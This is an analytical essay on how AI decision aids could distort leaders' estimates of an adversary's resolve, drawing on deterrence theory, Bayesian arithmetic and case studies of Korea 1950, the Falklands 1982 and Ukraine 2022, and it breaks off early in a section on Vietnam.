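# How AI decision aids might distort leaders' estimates of an adversary's resolve

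## What resolve is and why restraint is easy to misread

Resolve is how much loss and risk a state or its leader will bear over a particular issue before giving way. In a crisis, each side has to estimate the other's resolve. A government considering sending troops over a border, or a warship into disputed water, wants to know whether the adversary will fight or let the matter pass, but no source can give it a certain answer. Leaders have traditionally relied on diplomats' reports, intelligence and their own impressions of their counterparts. Many now also have decision aids, which are systems that give a leader or adviser an assessment, a forecast or a recommendation. These range from simple statistical scores to large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply).

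Much of the trouble in past crises came from observers who mistook an adversary's restraint for weakness, or for a sign that they themselves were safe, and acted on that belief. Restraint here means holding back from a response one could have made, for whatever reason. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes this mistake more or less common depends on why people make it, and most of the reasons have nothing to do with computers.

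### Resolve, capability and reputation

In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated capability, which is what a state can do, from resolve. He wrote that nobody doubts federal troops are available to defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. The army is the same in both cases, so the Frenchmen's doubt was about resolve. Schelling noted that military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do and leave its intentions aside, whereas deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response, is about intentions.

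In 1904, Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's and concluded that Japan would not dare attack, as the political scientist James Fearon (1995) recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately, and the Japanese government went to war. The Russians were wrong about the Japanese army, but even a correct estimate of its strength would not have shown them that Tokyo was willing to fight at even odds.

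In the lecture *Resolve in international politics*, Kertzer (2019) treats resolve as an interaction of stakes and traits. The situation determines what leaders stand to lose by fighting or by backing down, and leaders weigh those losses differently according to their patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. So a state can refuse to back down over one island and be indifferent to another, and a change of leader can change its resolve even if its military forces stay the same.

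Reputation is a third concept, which a contributor to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* defines as a state's record of past behaviour. Schelling thought such records mattered enormously because threats depend on one another. In his view, the United States had to stay in Berlin partly so that Soviet leaders would believe its promises elsewhere. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate since then. Some critics doubt that such reputations form at all, while Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that a state which backs down in one militarised dispute is more likely to face another challenge. Scholars therefore disagree about how good past conduct is as evidence of resolve, yet it is the kind of evidence that a database holds most of.

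Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, showed Americans a crisis between two unnamed countries and varied its details at random to measure how each affected their estimates of resolve. Respondents behaved like "intuitive deterrence theorists", relying mainly on capabilities, stakes, costly actions and conduct in earlier crises. Kertzer reports very similar results from 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, most of whom had sat on its foreign affairs and defence committee. Chubb and colleagues studied a real country, asking 13,051 people in eleven countries around China how it would act in a crisis with their own country. Estimates of China's resolve rose with estimates of its power, as the theory predicts, but dislike of China predicted them about as strongly. The respondents were citizens, not leaders, and the survey cannot show whether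 the dislike or the estimate came first. A fair test of an AI decision aid has to compare its estimates with those of people like these.

### Private information, signals and indices

Fearon's explanation of why states can't simply tell each other how far they will go starts from a puzzle about why wars happen at all. If two parties are dividing $100, and either can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum, fighting is worth $50 minus the $20 cost, or $30, to each. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Because war destroys value, some bargain that both prefer to fighting should always exist, assuming, as Fearon does, that the parties do not love gambling and that the stakes can be divided. He then has to explain why they fail to reach such a bargain.

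One explanation for war is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misstate. Suppose a state can seize some territory, leaving its neighbour to accept the loss or fight. If the state knew exactly how willing the neighbour was to fight, it would take as much as the neighbour would tolerate. Without that knowledge it faces a trade-off, because taking more brings a larger gain if the neighbour gives in but makes war more likely. Fearon showed that under very broad conditions the state's best choice carries some real chance of war, even though both sides are rational.

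Asking a neighbour whether it would fight does not help. If a declaration of firmness made the aggressor take less, every neighbour would make one, whether it meant to fight or not, and the aggressor would learn nothing from it. States also have motives to understate their resolve. A government may hide its willingness to fight to avoid inviting a first strike or looking like the aggressor. Fearon finds motives to overstate and to understate at work in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for military action against Serbia. The threat was sincere, but Berlin dismissed it as bluff. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he stood behind Austria and pretended to go along with British plans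 for mediation. London probably believed him, so Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

Robert Trager (2010) qualifies this conclusion in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. A threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, not only their dealings on the issue at hand, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to bluff. Words alone can therefore carry some information. This makes diplomatic language worth reading, by people or machines, though it does not make it reliable.

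Schelling's account raises a harder problem, which is that sometimes a government has not decided what it would do, so there is no secret to find. He described an American commitment as "not so much a policy as a prediction", because no government can decide in advance what it would do in every contingency. Before China attacked India in 1962, no file contained the answer to what Washington would do if China tried to destroy the Indian army. One could only predict what a president would decide when it happened. Even an intelligence service with every document in the adversary's capital, and a machine able to read them all overnight, would still have to forecast what the adversary would do.

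Observers therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake than words. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, and the field still uses his distinction. A signal is a statement or act meant to convey intentions, which an insincere actor could also produce. An index is evidence of intentions that observers believe is hard to fake, either because faking it would be too costly or because it is too integral to what the actor is, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. A speech promising to stand firm is a signal, while observers will usually treat a deployment that strips another front of troops as an index.

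In Fearon's theory, an action reveals resolve only if a less resolved state would hesitate to take it. He lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and leaders risking their standing at home. Schelling's example is the American garrison in West Berlin, some 7,000 soldiers who could not have stopped the Soviet army but who could, he wrote, die in a way that guaranteed the matter would not end there. The drawback is that the most convincing actions are convincing because they create a real risk of war.

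Whether something counts as an index also depends on the observer. Yarhi-Milo uses social unrest as an example in her 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will treat riots in the adversary's cities as an index of aggression, since hardly any government would stage them. A colleague who does not hold that theory will not. Software also depends on interpretation, because a person or a pattern in old data has to determine what an observation is evidence of.

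### When escalation pays

A simple formula shows how much an error in the estimate costs. Let B be what a leader gains if he escalates and the adversary yields, C what he loses if the adversary fights, and p the probability that it fights. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of escalating is

(1 − p) × B − p × C

and this is positive only when p is below B/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 4 the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

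If the true probability is 30% but a decision aid estimates 10%, the expected gain appears to be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 when it is actually 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The error of 20 percentage points makes a bad bet look like a good one. An equal error in the other direction, to 50%, would not change the advice to hold back, because the estimate would stay on the same side of the threshold.

The chance of war a leader can accept when escalating falls quickly as war gets worse. If losing would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, which is easily possible between nuclear powers, escalation is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 1%, so the leader needs to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. There have been too few such crises to check whether an adviser's or a machine's estimates are calibrated at probabilities this low, meaning that events happen about as often as the estimates imply.

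Resolve also affects both p and C. A resolved adversary is more likely to fight, which raises p, and will probably fight for longer, which raises C. An analyst who underrates its resolve may therefore estimate p correctly but set C too low. If he puts C at 2 when it is really 4, the threshold appears to be 33%, and a correct estimate of 30% for p wrongly seems low enough to justify acting.

The formula leaves out that real adversaries have more than two possible responses, that p depends on how much the leader demands, and that some leaders would accept heavy losses for a small chance of victory. Including these factors would not correct a leader's wrong estimate of p.

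### What restraint is worth as evidence

Leaders often estimate p from how the adversary behaved last time. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability based on evidence, shows how much that behaviour should change their estimate.

Suppose a leader begins with even odds that the adversary is resolved over some vital issue, meaning that it would fight if pushed. The adversary then holds back in a minor incident. Suppose a resolved adversary would hold back in such an incident 60% of the time, and an unresolved one 90% of the time. To update the estimate, the leader multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures, which is two thirds. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 3, and the probability that the adversary is resolved falls from 50% to 40%.

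The adversary holds back in three more incidents. If the leader counts each as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds by two thirds each time, and his estimate falls from 40% to 31%, then 23%, then about 16%. With B = 1 and C = 4, the fourth incident brings the estimate below the 20% threshold, and escalation seems worthwhile.

The four acts of restraint may not be independent evidence. If the adversary held back because the stakes were trivial, they were equally trivial each time, and a resolved adversary that let the first incident go would let the others go for the same reason. The four acts then count as one piece of evidence, and the estimated probability that the adversary is resolved should stay at 40%. Escalating at 40% has an expected loss of 1.0, whereas a leader who counted the acts separately would expect a gain of nearly 0.2. Real cases will mostly lie between full independence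 and full repetition, so the estimate should be a range from 16% to 40%, which includes the threshold for escalating.

People make this mistake on their own. A statistical model also makes it, potentially on a larger scale, if each incident is a separate row in its data and nobody has built in their shared cause. Ten such incidents, counted separately, would push the estimate below 2%, which looks like near certainty but still rests on a single fact. However, a model can quickly calculate the estimate with and without the shared cause and show both results, which a leader with a strong hunch rarely does himself.

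The record also contains many minor incidents but few serious challenges to vital interests, partly because deterrence works, and more data of the same kind will not fill that gap. China's last large-scale uses of force against its neighbours, as Chubb and colleagues point out, were against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 and 1988. Anyone who estimates Chinese resolve over Taiwan from the past twenty years is using small disputes to predict a large one. Western restraint over the Berlin Wall could have misled Soviet planners in a similar way. In Schelling's reading, the Western powers could let the Wall go up in 1961 because their commitment to the city as a whole was vague, whereas their commitment to West Berlin was precise and they had troops there. If Soviet planners had concluded from the Wall that the West would not defend West Berlin, they could have started a war.

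Restraint may not be even weak evidence of weakness, although the calculation so far has assumed that it is. Using formal models of crisis bargaining, Kenkel and Schram (2024) found that more resolved actors take greater risks when the sides compete only in running risks. But when resolve also affects how willing a state is to compete at lower levels, the more resolved actor may choose the less risky or less decisive measure. The ratio of two thirds in the example could therefore be inverted. If the 60% and the 90% were swapped, a single act of restraint would raise the estimate of resolve from 50% to 60%.

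Something like this happened in 2012 at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed atoll in the South China Sea. China conspicuously kept its navy away, but it stepped up economic and political pressure, refused to back down, and took control of the shoal after a three-month standoff with the Philippines. An observer who measured resolve by the number of warships in sight would have predicted the wrong outcome. Chubb and colleagues sensibly ask what exactly a state is resolved to do, so they measure military, economic and general resolve separately.

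### Two opposite errors

Reading restraint as weakness, or as proof that no attack is coming, leads a government to push too hard or lower its guard. The opposite error, reading ordinary activity as preparation for attack, leads it to mobilise or even strike first against an adversary that had planned nothing. The same behaviour can lead observers to either error. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired dozens of ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. Chubb and colleagues write that many foreign observers saw readiness to use force. Others saw a government that would not carry out its dire threats.

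Bayes' rule applies to alarming signs as well. Suppose that an adversary prepares an attack in one month out of a hundred, and that large exercises accompany nine in ten real preparations but also occur in one ordinary month in ten. An exercise then raises the probability of attack from 1% to about 8%. An analyst who notices only that exercises nearly always come before attacks will put it far higher. Which error an observer makes depends a lot on what he already believed. Evidence about intentions is very ambiguous, and Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that the more ambiguous the data are, the more an existing theory shapes how people read them.

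An AI system could make a rival seem either more or less likely to fight than it is. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the players sending extra surveillance aircraft and sensors towards a fictional nuclear rival, and worrying that the rival's automated warning system could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. There was also the opposite worry that a model trained on past data, in which wars are rare, would treat war as improbable and might underestimate the risk of one that was approaching. CSIS told half the players how advanced the rival's AI was and left the other half to guess, and found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups handled the opening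 of the crisis. With so few players, the games could have detected only a large difference. The organisers also scripted the rival's moves, so the games could not show how two sides might reinforce each other's misreadings.

### Where a decision aid enters

Attempts to turn this kind of judgement into a method are old. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* discusses the US National Indications Center, whose Cold War task was strategic warning, or telling the government that an attack was likely before the enemy launched it. Radar and other sensors can detect an attack under way, but Ramsey and Boerner explained that strategic warning means estimating the enemy's intentions, and that much of the evidence for those is hard to put into numbers.

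Current decision aids include scores that add up a list of indicators, image classifiers that pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, forecasting models that output a probability, and language models that summarise reports, answer questions or play the part of the foreign leader. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts the uses that bear on intentions into intelligence collection and analysis, decision support and, at the extreme, delegation of the decision itself. Because deterrence tends to fail when states lack information, she expects better inferences about an adversary's intent to strengthen it, provided the algorithms are reliable and the data not too biased. She also warns that even the models' engineers struggle to trace how a model reached a particular output.

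An aid can enter the process at five points, and each touches a different part of the calculation above.

- **Collection.** The aid picks which messages, images and places get attention. Whatever it passes over never becomes evidence, and an adversary who knows what it looks for can supply it.
- **Analysis.** The aid classifies what came in and links it together. This is where four incidents become four pieces of evidence or one, and where an exercise becomes routine or ominous.
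- **Forecast.** The aid puts a figure on p. The figure carries every earlier assumption inside it, usually out of sight.
- **Briefing.** The aid condenses the analysis for a busy reader. A range of 16% to 40% can turn into "unlikely to respond" in one sentence.
- **Decision.** The aid recommends an option or, if a government lets it, takes one. It then needs values for B and C as well, and those are political judgements.

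The last two points concern the leader, who can misuse a sound analysis. He may defer to the AI and stop looking for contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He may also ignore it. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British and American assessments of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services gave priority to the military hardware they had spent years counting. A percentage is the sort of colourless evidence she expects leaders to overlook. And if a leader believes a correct estimate of 30% but escalates because he has put the cost of war at half its true size, the error is his own.

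## Misjudgments made without AI: Korea 1950, the Falklands 1982 and Ukraine 2022

Governments misjudged each other's resolve before leaders had language models to consult, when they relied on newspapers, agents, intercepted messages and their own impressions. In Korea, the Falklands and Ukraine, the attacker expected little resistance, and a second government also misjudged who would fight.

### Korea, June 1950

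In early 1950, an observer in Moscow could see several signs that the United States would not fight for South Korea. American troops had left in 1949. According to Rose's *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (2001), they left the South Korean army with light weapons and little training, while the departing Soviet forces left a well-equipped army in the North. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, publicly described an American defence line in Asia that followed a chain of islands and excluded Korea. The United States had also sent no troops to stop the Communists from winning the Chinese civil war.

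The historian Kathryn Weathersby says in American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America* that for most of 1949 Stalin was extremely worried about a war with the United States. Yet in April 1950 he approved North Korean leader Kim Il-sung's invasion plan, after Kim assured him that the South would fall within weeks, too fast for an American rescue. For American RadioWorks, Weathersby summed up his logic about the Americans: "they didn't intervene in China, they're not going to intervene in Korea." The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* contrasts this account with a rival one, in which Stalin wanted the Americans to get entangled in Asia. If the rival account is right, he misjudged much less.

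On the more common account, the evidence showed that Washington gave Korea a low priority and did not want to keep an army there, but not what it would do after an invasion. Its decision to stay out of China was weak evidence about Korea, since a war in China would have been vastly larger. Some signs also pointed the other way. In the summer of 1949 President Truman told Congress that the United States would not fail to provide aid to Korea, and a secret policy paper he had approved that March warned that Soviet domination of the whole peninsula would threaten American interests. A spy who read everything in Washington would have found that warning and the withdrawal orders, but no decision to fight, because nobody had made one. Truman authorised the use of ground troops on 30 June 1950, five days after the invasion. As Schelling argued about commitments generally, Stalin needed a prediction,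 which he could not have got from the files.

In the same weeks, analysts in Washington also wrongly concluded that North Korea would not attack. They reasoned that only Moscow could order an attack, that it would be the prelude to a world war, and that Moscow was not ready for one. Meanwhile, they received and passed on accurate reports that the North had moved civilians away from the border, reserved transport for the military and brought up infantry and tanks. On 19 June the CIA called North Korea a Soviet satellite with no initiative of its own, and the State Department and the armed services' intelligence staffs agreed. The next day the CIA reported that the North could invade at any time.

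Accounts differ on whether this was an intelligence failure. The CIA maintains in *The Korean War Controversy* that it gave strategic warning of a possible invasion and lacked only the date, time and place. Thomas Patton, who had worked on the subject until 1952, called Rose's article unbalanced and an injustice to the analysts in *A Personal Perspective* (his 2002 reply). Both sides agree that the description of the North Korean army was good. The weak point was the belief about Moscow, which determined how analysts interpreted that description. A decision aid trained on the CIA's weekly summaries from 1948 to 1950 would have absorbed the same belief, because it appeared in nearly all of them.

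### China's warnings, autumn 1950

The belief survived the invasion because analysts attributed the attack to Moscow. By August the North Korean advance had stalled, and the question was whether China would enter the war. According to Rose, Mao Zedong told his Politburo on 4 August that an American victory in Korea would threaten China and that China had to intervene. American signals intelligence tracked Chinese armies moving towards the border, and General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo estimated that 246,000 regular soldiers and 374,000 militia were in Manchuria by late August.

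The Chinese government also issued warnings through K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Peking. In late September the acting chief of staff of the Chinese army told him that China would never let American forces reach its territory, and the Indian and British governments passed this on to the Americans. In the early hours of 3 October Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, summoned Panikkar and told him that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South. American officials discounted the message partly because they considered Panikkar sympathetic to Peking, and partly because the threat looked like an attempt to influence an upcoming United Nations vote on Korea. Acheson had already told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness".

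Their suspicion was reasonable, since a government that had no intention of fighting could have sent the same message. But the armies on the border were much harder to fake, and they also suggested that China would fight. Invented numbers can illustrate the combined effect. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that China will fight. If China would issue such a warning 90% of the time when it meant to fight and 45% of the time when it was bluffing, the warning doubles the odds and raises the chance to about 10%. If China would mass troops 90% of the time when it meant to fight and 30% of the time when it was only guarding its border, the troops triple those odds and raise the chance to 24%.

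On 12 October the CIA concluded that full-scale Chinese intervention "is not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. That sentence would have been true if the probability were 24%, but it would have been a poor basis for advancing. The threshold in the earlier example was 20%, and that assumed war was only four times as bad as success was good. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told MacArthur to continue north as long as there was no threat of major Chinese or Soviet intervention, so the decision depended on a probability that analysts had expressed only as "not probable".

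The CIA was right that Moscow was cautious, but Beijing made the decision to intervene. On 8 October Stalin told Mao that he could not provide the supplies and air cover Mao wanted, and asked him not to launch a large offensive against the Americans. Five days later the Chinese Politburo decided to intervene anyway.

MacArthur told Truman on 15 October that there was little chance of large-scale Chinese intervention. Rose dates the entry of three Chinese armies into Korea to 13 and 14 October, though most histories give 19 October. The Chinese attacked at the end of the month and broke off contact in early November. MacArthur's headquarters took this pause as evidence that China had sent only a limited force, and on 24 November he began what he expected to be the last offensive of the war. The main Chinese attack started the next day and drove his troops back out of the North.

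### The Falklands: how Buenos Aires read Britain

The Falkland Islands are a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Argentina's military junta invaded them on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet and retook them by mid-June. The fullest account of the prelude is the *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), known as the Franks Report after Lord Franks, who chaired the Committee of Privy Counsellors that wrote it. The committee read the cabinet papers and every intelligence report on the islands from the beginning of 1981.

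In June 1981 the British government announced that, to save money, it would withdraw HMS Endurance, an ice-patrol ship and the only regular Royal Navy presence in the area. Lord Carrington, the Foreign Secretary, had warned the Defence Secretary, John Nott, that Argentina would see this as a weaker commitment to the Falklands. Argentine newspapers did see it that way, and reported that Britain was abandoning the islands' protection. That September British intelligence quoted an Argentine diplomatic view that the withdrawal was a deliberate political gesture, because its implications for the South Atlantic were too large for it to be just a way to save money. Carrington asked Nott to reconsider in January 1982, and Nott refused.

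Argentina had seen other signs of British restraint over the years. Britain had responded weakly when Argentina set up a post on the uninhabited island of Southern Thule in 1976, it still sold Argentina arms, and it kept only 42 lightly armed marines on the Falklands. This record was accurate but incomplete. In November 1977, when talks seemed likely to fail, the British government secretly sent two frigates and a nuclear-powered submarine to the area. It had also backed its negotiations with undisclosed naval deployments in 1976. Argentina could see the reductions in British forces but not these ships. An AI system trained on the public record would have had the same gap in its data, as would a person relying on that record.

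While the war was still going on, General Leopoldo Galtieri, the president, told Oriana Fallaci that a British response had seemed possible but never likely, and that he personally had considered it "totally improbable" (*Entrevista de la periodista italiana Oriana Fallaci al general Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri*, 1982). He asked why a country in the heart of Europe should care so much about distant islands that served none of its national interests. In an interview after the war, his foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, said the junta had wanted only to force negotiations (MercoPress, *Falklands war a mistake bombing raid reversed withdrawal decision*, 2007).

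Both men were defending themselves, but Argentina's own inquiry found much the same thing. *La conducción política en el Informe de la Comisión de Análisis* (Chao, 2023) describes how a commission of six retired officers faulted the junta for assuming, without a proper assessment, that Britain would respond diplomatically and that the United States would not accept a military escalation. The commission asked Galtieri whether the foreign ministry had ever produced the study of the world situation that the junta's planning directive called for, and he could not recall. When Costa Méndez told the commission that he had never doubted Britain would intervene militarily, its members asked why he had not pointed out the junta's mistake.

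Galtieri concluded more than the evidence supported. Britain's unwillingness to pay for a serious garrison in peacetime was weak evidence of what it would do once Argentine soldiers had taken British territory and its inhabitants by force. Ministers had publicly repeated their commitment to defend the islanders, and on the evening of 1 April President Reagan told Galtieri by telephone that Britain would treat an attack as a cause of war. That warning may have come too late, since intelligence indicated that the orders to occupy the islands had gone out that day.

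Argentina's leaders, too, could not have learned from Britain's files whether it would fight for the Falklands. In September 1981 Britain's Chiefs of Staff approved a paper concluding that a task force could not be certain of retaking the islands if they were already occupied when it arrived. In the run-up to the invasion, the cabinet first heard about the dispute on 25 March 1982. It agreed to send the fleet only on the evening of 2 April, after the landing.

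### The Falklands: how London read Argentina

In July 1981 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's agreed assessments, judged that Argentina would prefer to pursue its claim to the Falklands peacefully and would probably begin with diplomatic and economic pressure, such as cutting the islands' air service. In the final paragraph, the committee added that Argentina might act swiftly and without warning if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer, and said it could not rule out a full-scale invasion. Readers remembered the predicted gradual escalation better than the possibility of a sudden attack.

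Over the next eight months a new government took power in Buenos Aires and demanded a settlement within a year. On 1 March 1982 its foreign ministry reserved the right to choose another procedure if talks failed, and a newspaper columnist with good official connections wrote of taking the islands by force. In November, December and January the assessments staff considered updating the July paper, and each time decided against it. They began a new one in March but never finished it. As late as 31 March they wrote that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force.

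The Committee of Privy Counsellors gave three reasons for the misjudgment. Officials underestimated how much the deadline mattered to Argentina and assumed that any escalation would be orderly. They also gave too much weight to the long history of the dispute, in which Argentina had often made threats, and sometimes acted aggressively, without a serious confrontation following. Galtieri, too, relied too much on past behavior, taking years of British restraint as proof that Britain would not fight.

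The committee also suspected that the assessments staff had trusted reassuring secret reports over worrying coverage in the Argentine press. Language models are good at reading many foreign newspapers quickly, so an aid might have helped here. But a secret report had already explained the press campaign as a way of putting pressure on Britain before the talks. An analyst who accepted this explanation could have interpreted even a perfect summary of the articles the same way.

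The committee concluded, however, that nobody could have foreseen an invasion on 2 April, because the junta seems to have decided on it only in the last days of March or on 1 April, after riots in Buenos Aires and an incident on the British island of South Georgia. At the start of March, a good forecast would have been something like a raised risk that Argentina would use force at short notice. That might still have been useful, because a deterrent force had to sail by about 5 March to arrive in time. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, later said she had never expected the invasion because it was "such a stupid thing to do" (quoted on MercoPress, 2012). Acheson had made the same judgement about China. Both worked out what a sensible adversary would do, using their own idea of what was at stake.

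### Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

At the end of February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized government buildings in Crimea and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Ukraine's president had fled, and the interim government, only days old, did not order its garrisons to fight. Many of their servicemen changed sides. Russia annexed the peninsula in March with hardly a shot fired, and Western governments responded with limited sanctions.

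This was better evidence about the condition of the Ukrainian state, which was in the middle of a revolution and had an army in disrepair, than about whether Ukrainians would fight for it, though a Russian planner could take it as evidence that they would not. From April 2014 Ukrainian forces did fight, against Russian-backed separatists and at times Russian troops in the eastern Donbas region, in a war that killed some 14,000 people before 2022. By then, Ukraine's record of resistance was more recent and far longer than the episode that suggested otherwise.

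Russia's actions in February 2022 show that its leaders expected a quick victory. They sent airborne troops to an airfield outside Kyiv and armoured columns down the roads towards the capital. On the second day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin publicly urged Ukrainian soldiers to take power from their own government. On the third, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then removed it. The article is unusually good evidence of what Moscow believed, because nobody would stage such an embarrassment. The Ukrainians held Kyiv, and by early April the Russian troops had left its outskirts.

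The Russian records are closed, so it is uncertain how much of this expectation came from Crimea. Putin also argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and someone who believes that has little reason to expect Ukrainians to die resisting Russians.

American intelligence agencies publicly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine for months beforehand, but they misjudged what would happen next. Officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Ukraine was a friendly country, not an adversary, but the problem is the same, because satellite images that gave an accurate count of Russian battalions could not show how hard Ukrainians would fight. There was some evidence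 of their resolve. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, a third of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion with arms. That figure could have supported a forecast of either collapse or resistance, depending on whether the analyst thought a third was a lot. The Afghan army had also collapsed in August 2021, faster than Washington expected, which may have made analysts readier to expect another collapse.

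### Which evidence leaders and agencies trust

These cases suggest that leaders and intelligence agencies misjudge adversaries in different ways, an idea Yarhi-Milo tested systematically in work that became her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*. She compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The first is that they look at the adversary's costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, and the second is that they look at its military capabilities. The third, her own "selective attention" thesis, is that leaders favour their own theories and impressions while agencies favour weapons counts.

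*In the Eye of the Beholder*, the article that preceded the book, examines one British case from the 1930s and two American cases from the Carter and Reagan years. Its summary reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations. The interviewer in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* adds that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

Under Bayes' rule, two observers who start with different beliefs should both revise them when strong evidence arrives, even if they still disagree afterwards. Yarhi-Milo expects some leaders not to revise theirs at all, because the evidence is dull or does not fit their theory. She also expects hawks to explain away an adversary's reassuring acts as deception or economic necessity, while doves accept them. If she is right, giving a leader a better estimate may not change the leader's mind.

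Galtieri fits the pattern closely. As army commander he had visited the United States twice in 1981, and he told Fallaci that his personal relations with the Reagan administration were excellent. He had therefore counted on American neutrality and felt betrayed when Washington sided with Britain. The CIA fits the other half of the pattern, since its reports on Korea carefully tracked Chinese capability but misjudged Chinese intent.

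The British case fits this pattern less well. Britain's intelligence staff had no satellite photographs of Argentine forces and no coverage of their movements within Argentina, so they had little to count and relied on secret reports of opinion in Buenos Aires. Some of the most reassuring impressions did come from personal meetings. One British visitor left a conversation with Costa Méndez, who was not a member of the junta that would decide, convinced that an invasion was unlikely.

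Yarhi-Milo's study has two limits when applied to crises. She looked at long-term intentions, whereas leaders in a crisis must estimate how far an adversary will go over one issue in the coming weeks. She also examined which evidence leaders and agencies use, not whether their assessments were correct. Her finding therefore can't show that agencies judge better than leaders, and the Korean and Ukrainian cases give no reason to assume that they do.

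### Correct estimates leave little trace

One objection to drawing lessons from Korea, the Falklands and Ukraine is that they are famous because someone misjudged them. When a government correctly judges that its rival will fight, it usually backs off, and historians have no war to write about. Governments also appoint committees of inquiry after disasters, so errors like Israel's in 1973 and 2023 become well known.

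The Falklands case strongly supports this objection. In 1965 Britain's intelligence committee judged an Argentine assault unlikely, and none came until 1982. Someone who predicted "no invasion" every year from 1965 to 1982 would have been right seventeen times out of eighteen. The public knows about Britain's secret deployment of 1977 largely because of the inquiry into the 1982 invasion. Even now nobody can tell whether the officials who saw a high risk in 1977 were right, because nobody knows whether Argentina would have used force if the talks had broken down.

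A study of failures alone also can't show whether a habit of reasoning made them more likely. Suppose leaders misjudged the adversary in 10 of 200 crises, and in eight of those ten they had relied on the adversary's past restraint. If they also relied on it in 152 of the 190 successes, the error rate is 5% with the habit (8 of 160) and 5% without it (2 of 40), so the habit doesn't explain the errors. If they relied on it in only 38 of the successes, the rate is 17% with the habit (8 of 46) and about 1% without it (2 of 154).

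The documents from these three wars show how unaided leaders err, though not how often. They record what people saw, what they concluded from it and what the other side was actually thinking. For example, Washington's analysts attributed China's decision to Moscow, which shows how they reasoned in that case, even if they handled many other crises well. The documents also show that some people judged better with much the same evidence. Carrington predicted how Argentina would interpret the withdrawal of Endurance, and the British ambassador in Buenos Aires warned in October 1981 that Argentina might conclude that talking was a waste of time. Comparing them with their colleagues is more informative than comparing the whole government with hindsight, but it has its own bias, because someone in almost any large bureaucracy will have made the right prediction.

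Some other evidence is not selected for failure. Yarhi-Milo did not choose her cases as failures, since she left open whether the assessments were right. Experiments such as Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo's record every respondent's answer, and a forecasting contest scores every forecast, including the unremarkable correct ones. But no real war is at stake in experiments and contests. A machine's forecasts are usually available as a complete list, whereas the record of human judgments consists mostly of the worst ones, so comparing a program's average score with Stalin's or Galtieri's mistake would make the program look better than it should. A fair comparison needs people and machines to answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the result.

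## Vietnam, 1964 to 1968: measuring an enemy's breaking point

Stalin and Galtieri judged their adversaries largely by impression, but US officials in the Vietnam War collected data. They counted enemy dead, graded villages for security and paid researchers to interview prisoners, and many expected the figures to show when North Vietnam was close to giving up. The figures covered North Vietnam's losses, but not how much loss its leaders would accept.

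A settlement in 1954 had divided Vietnam into a Communist North, ruled from Hanoi, and a non-Communist South, ruled from Saigon. By 1964 the Viet Cong, Communist insurgents in the South directed by Hanoi, were gaining ground, and coups had left the Saigon government too weak to stop them.

### Gradual pressure

Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Council, believed that bombing North Vietnam could save the South. According to the CIA's history of these decisions, written by former CIA officer Harold Ford, Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in early 1964 that Hanoi might call off the war for fear of losing its new industry and becoming dependent on China.

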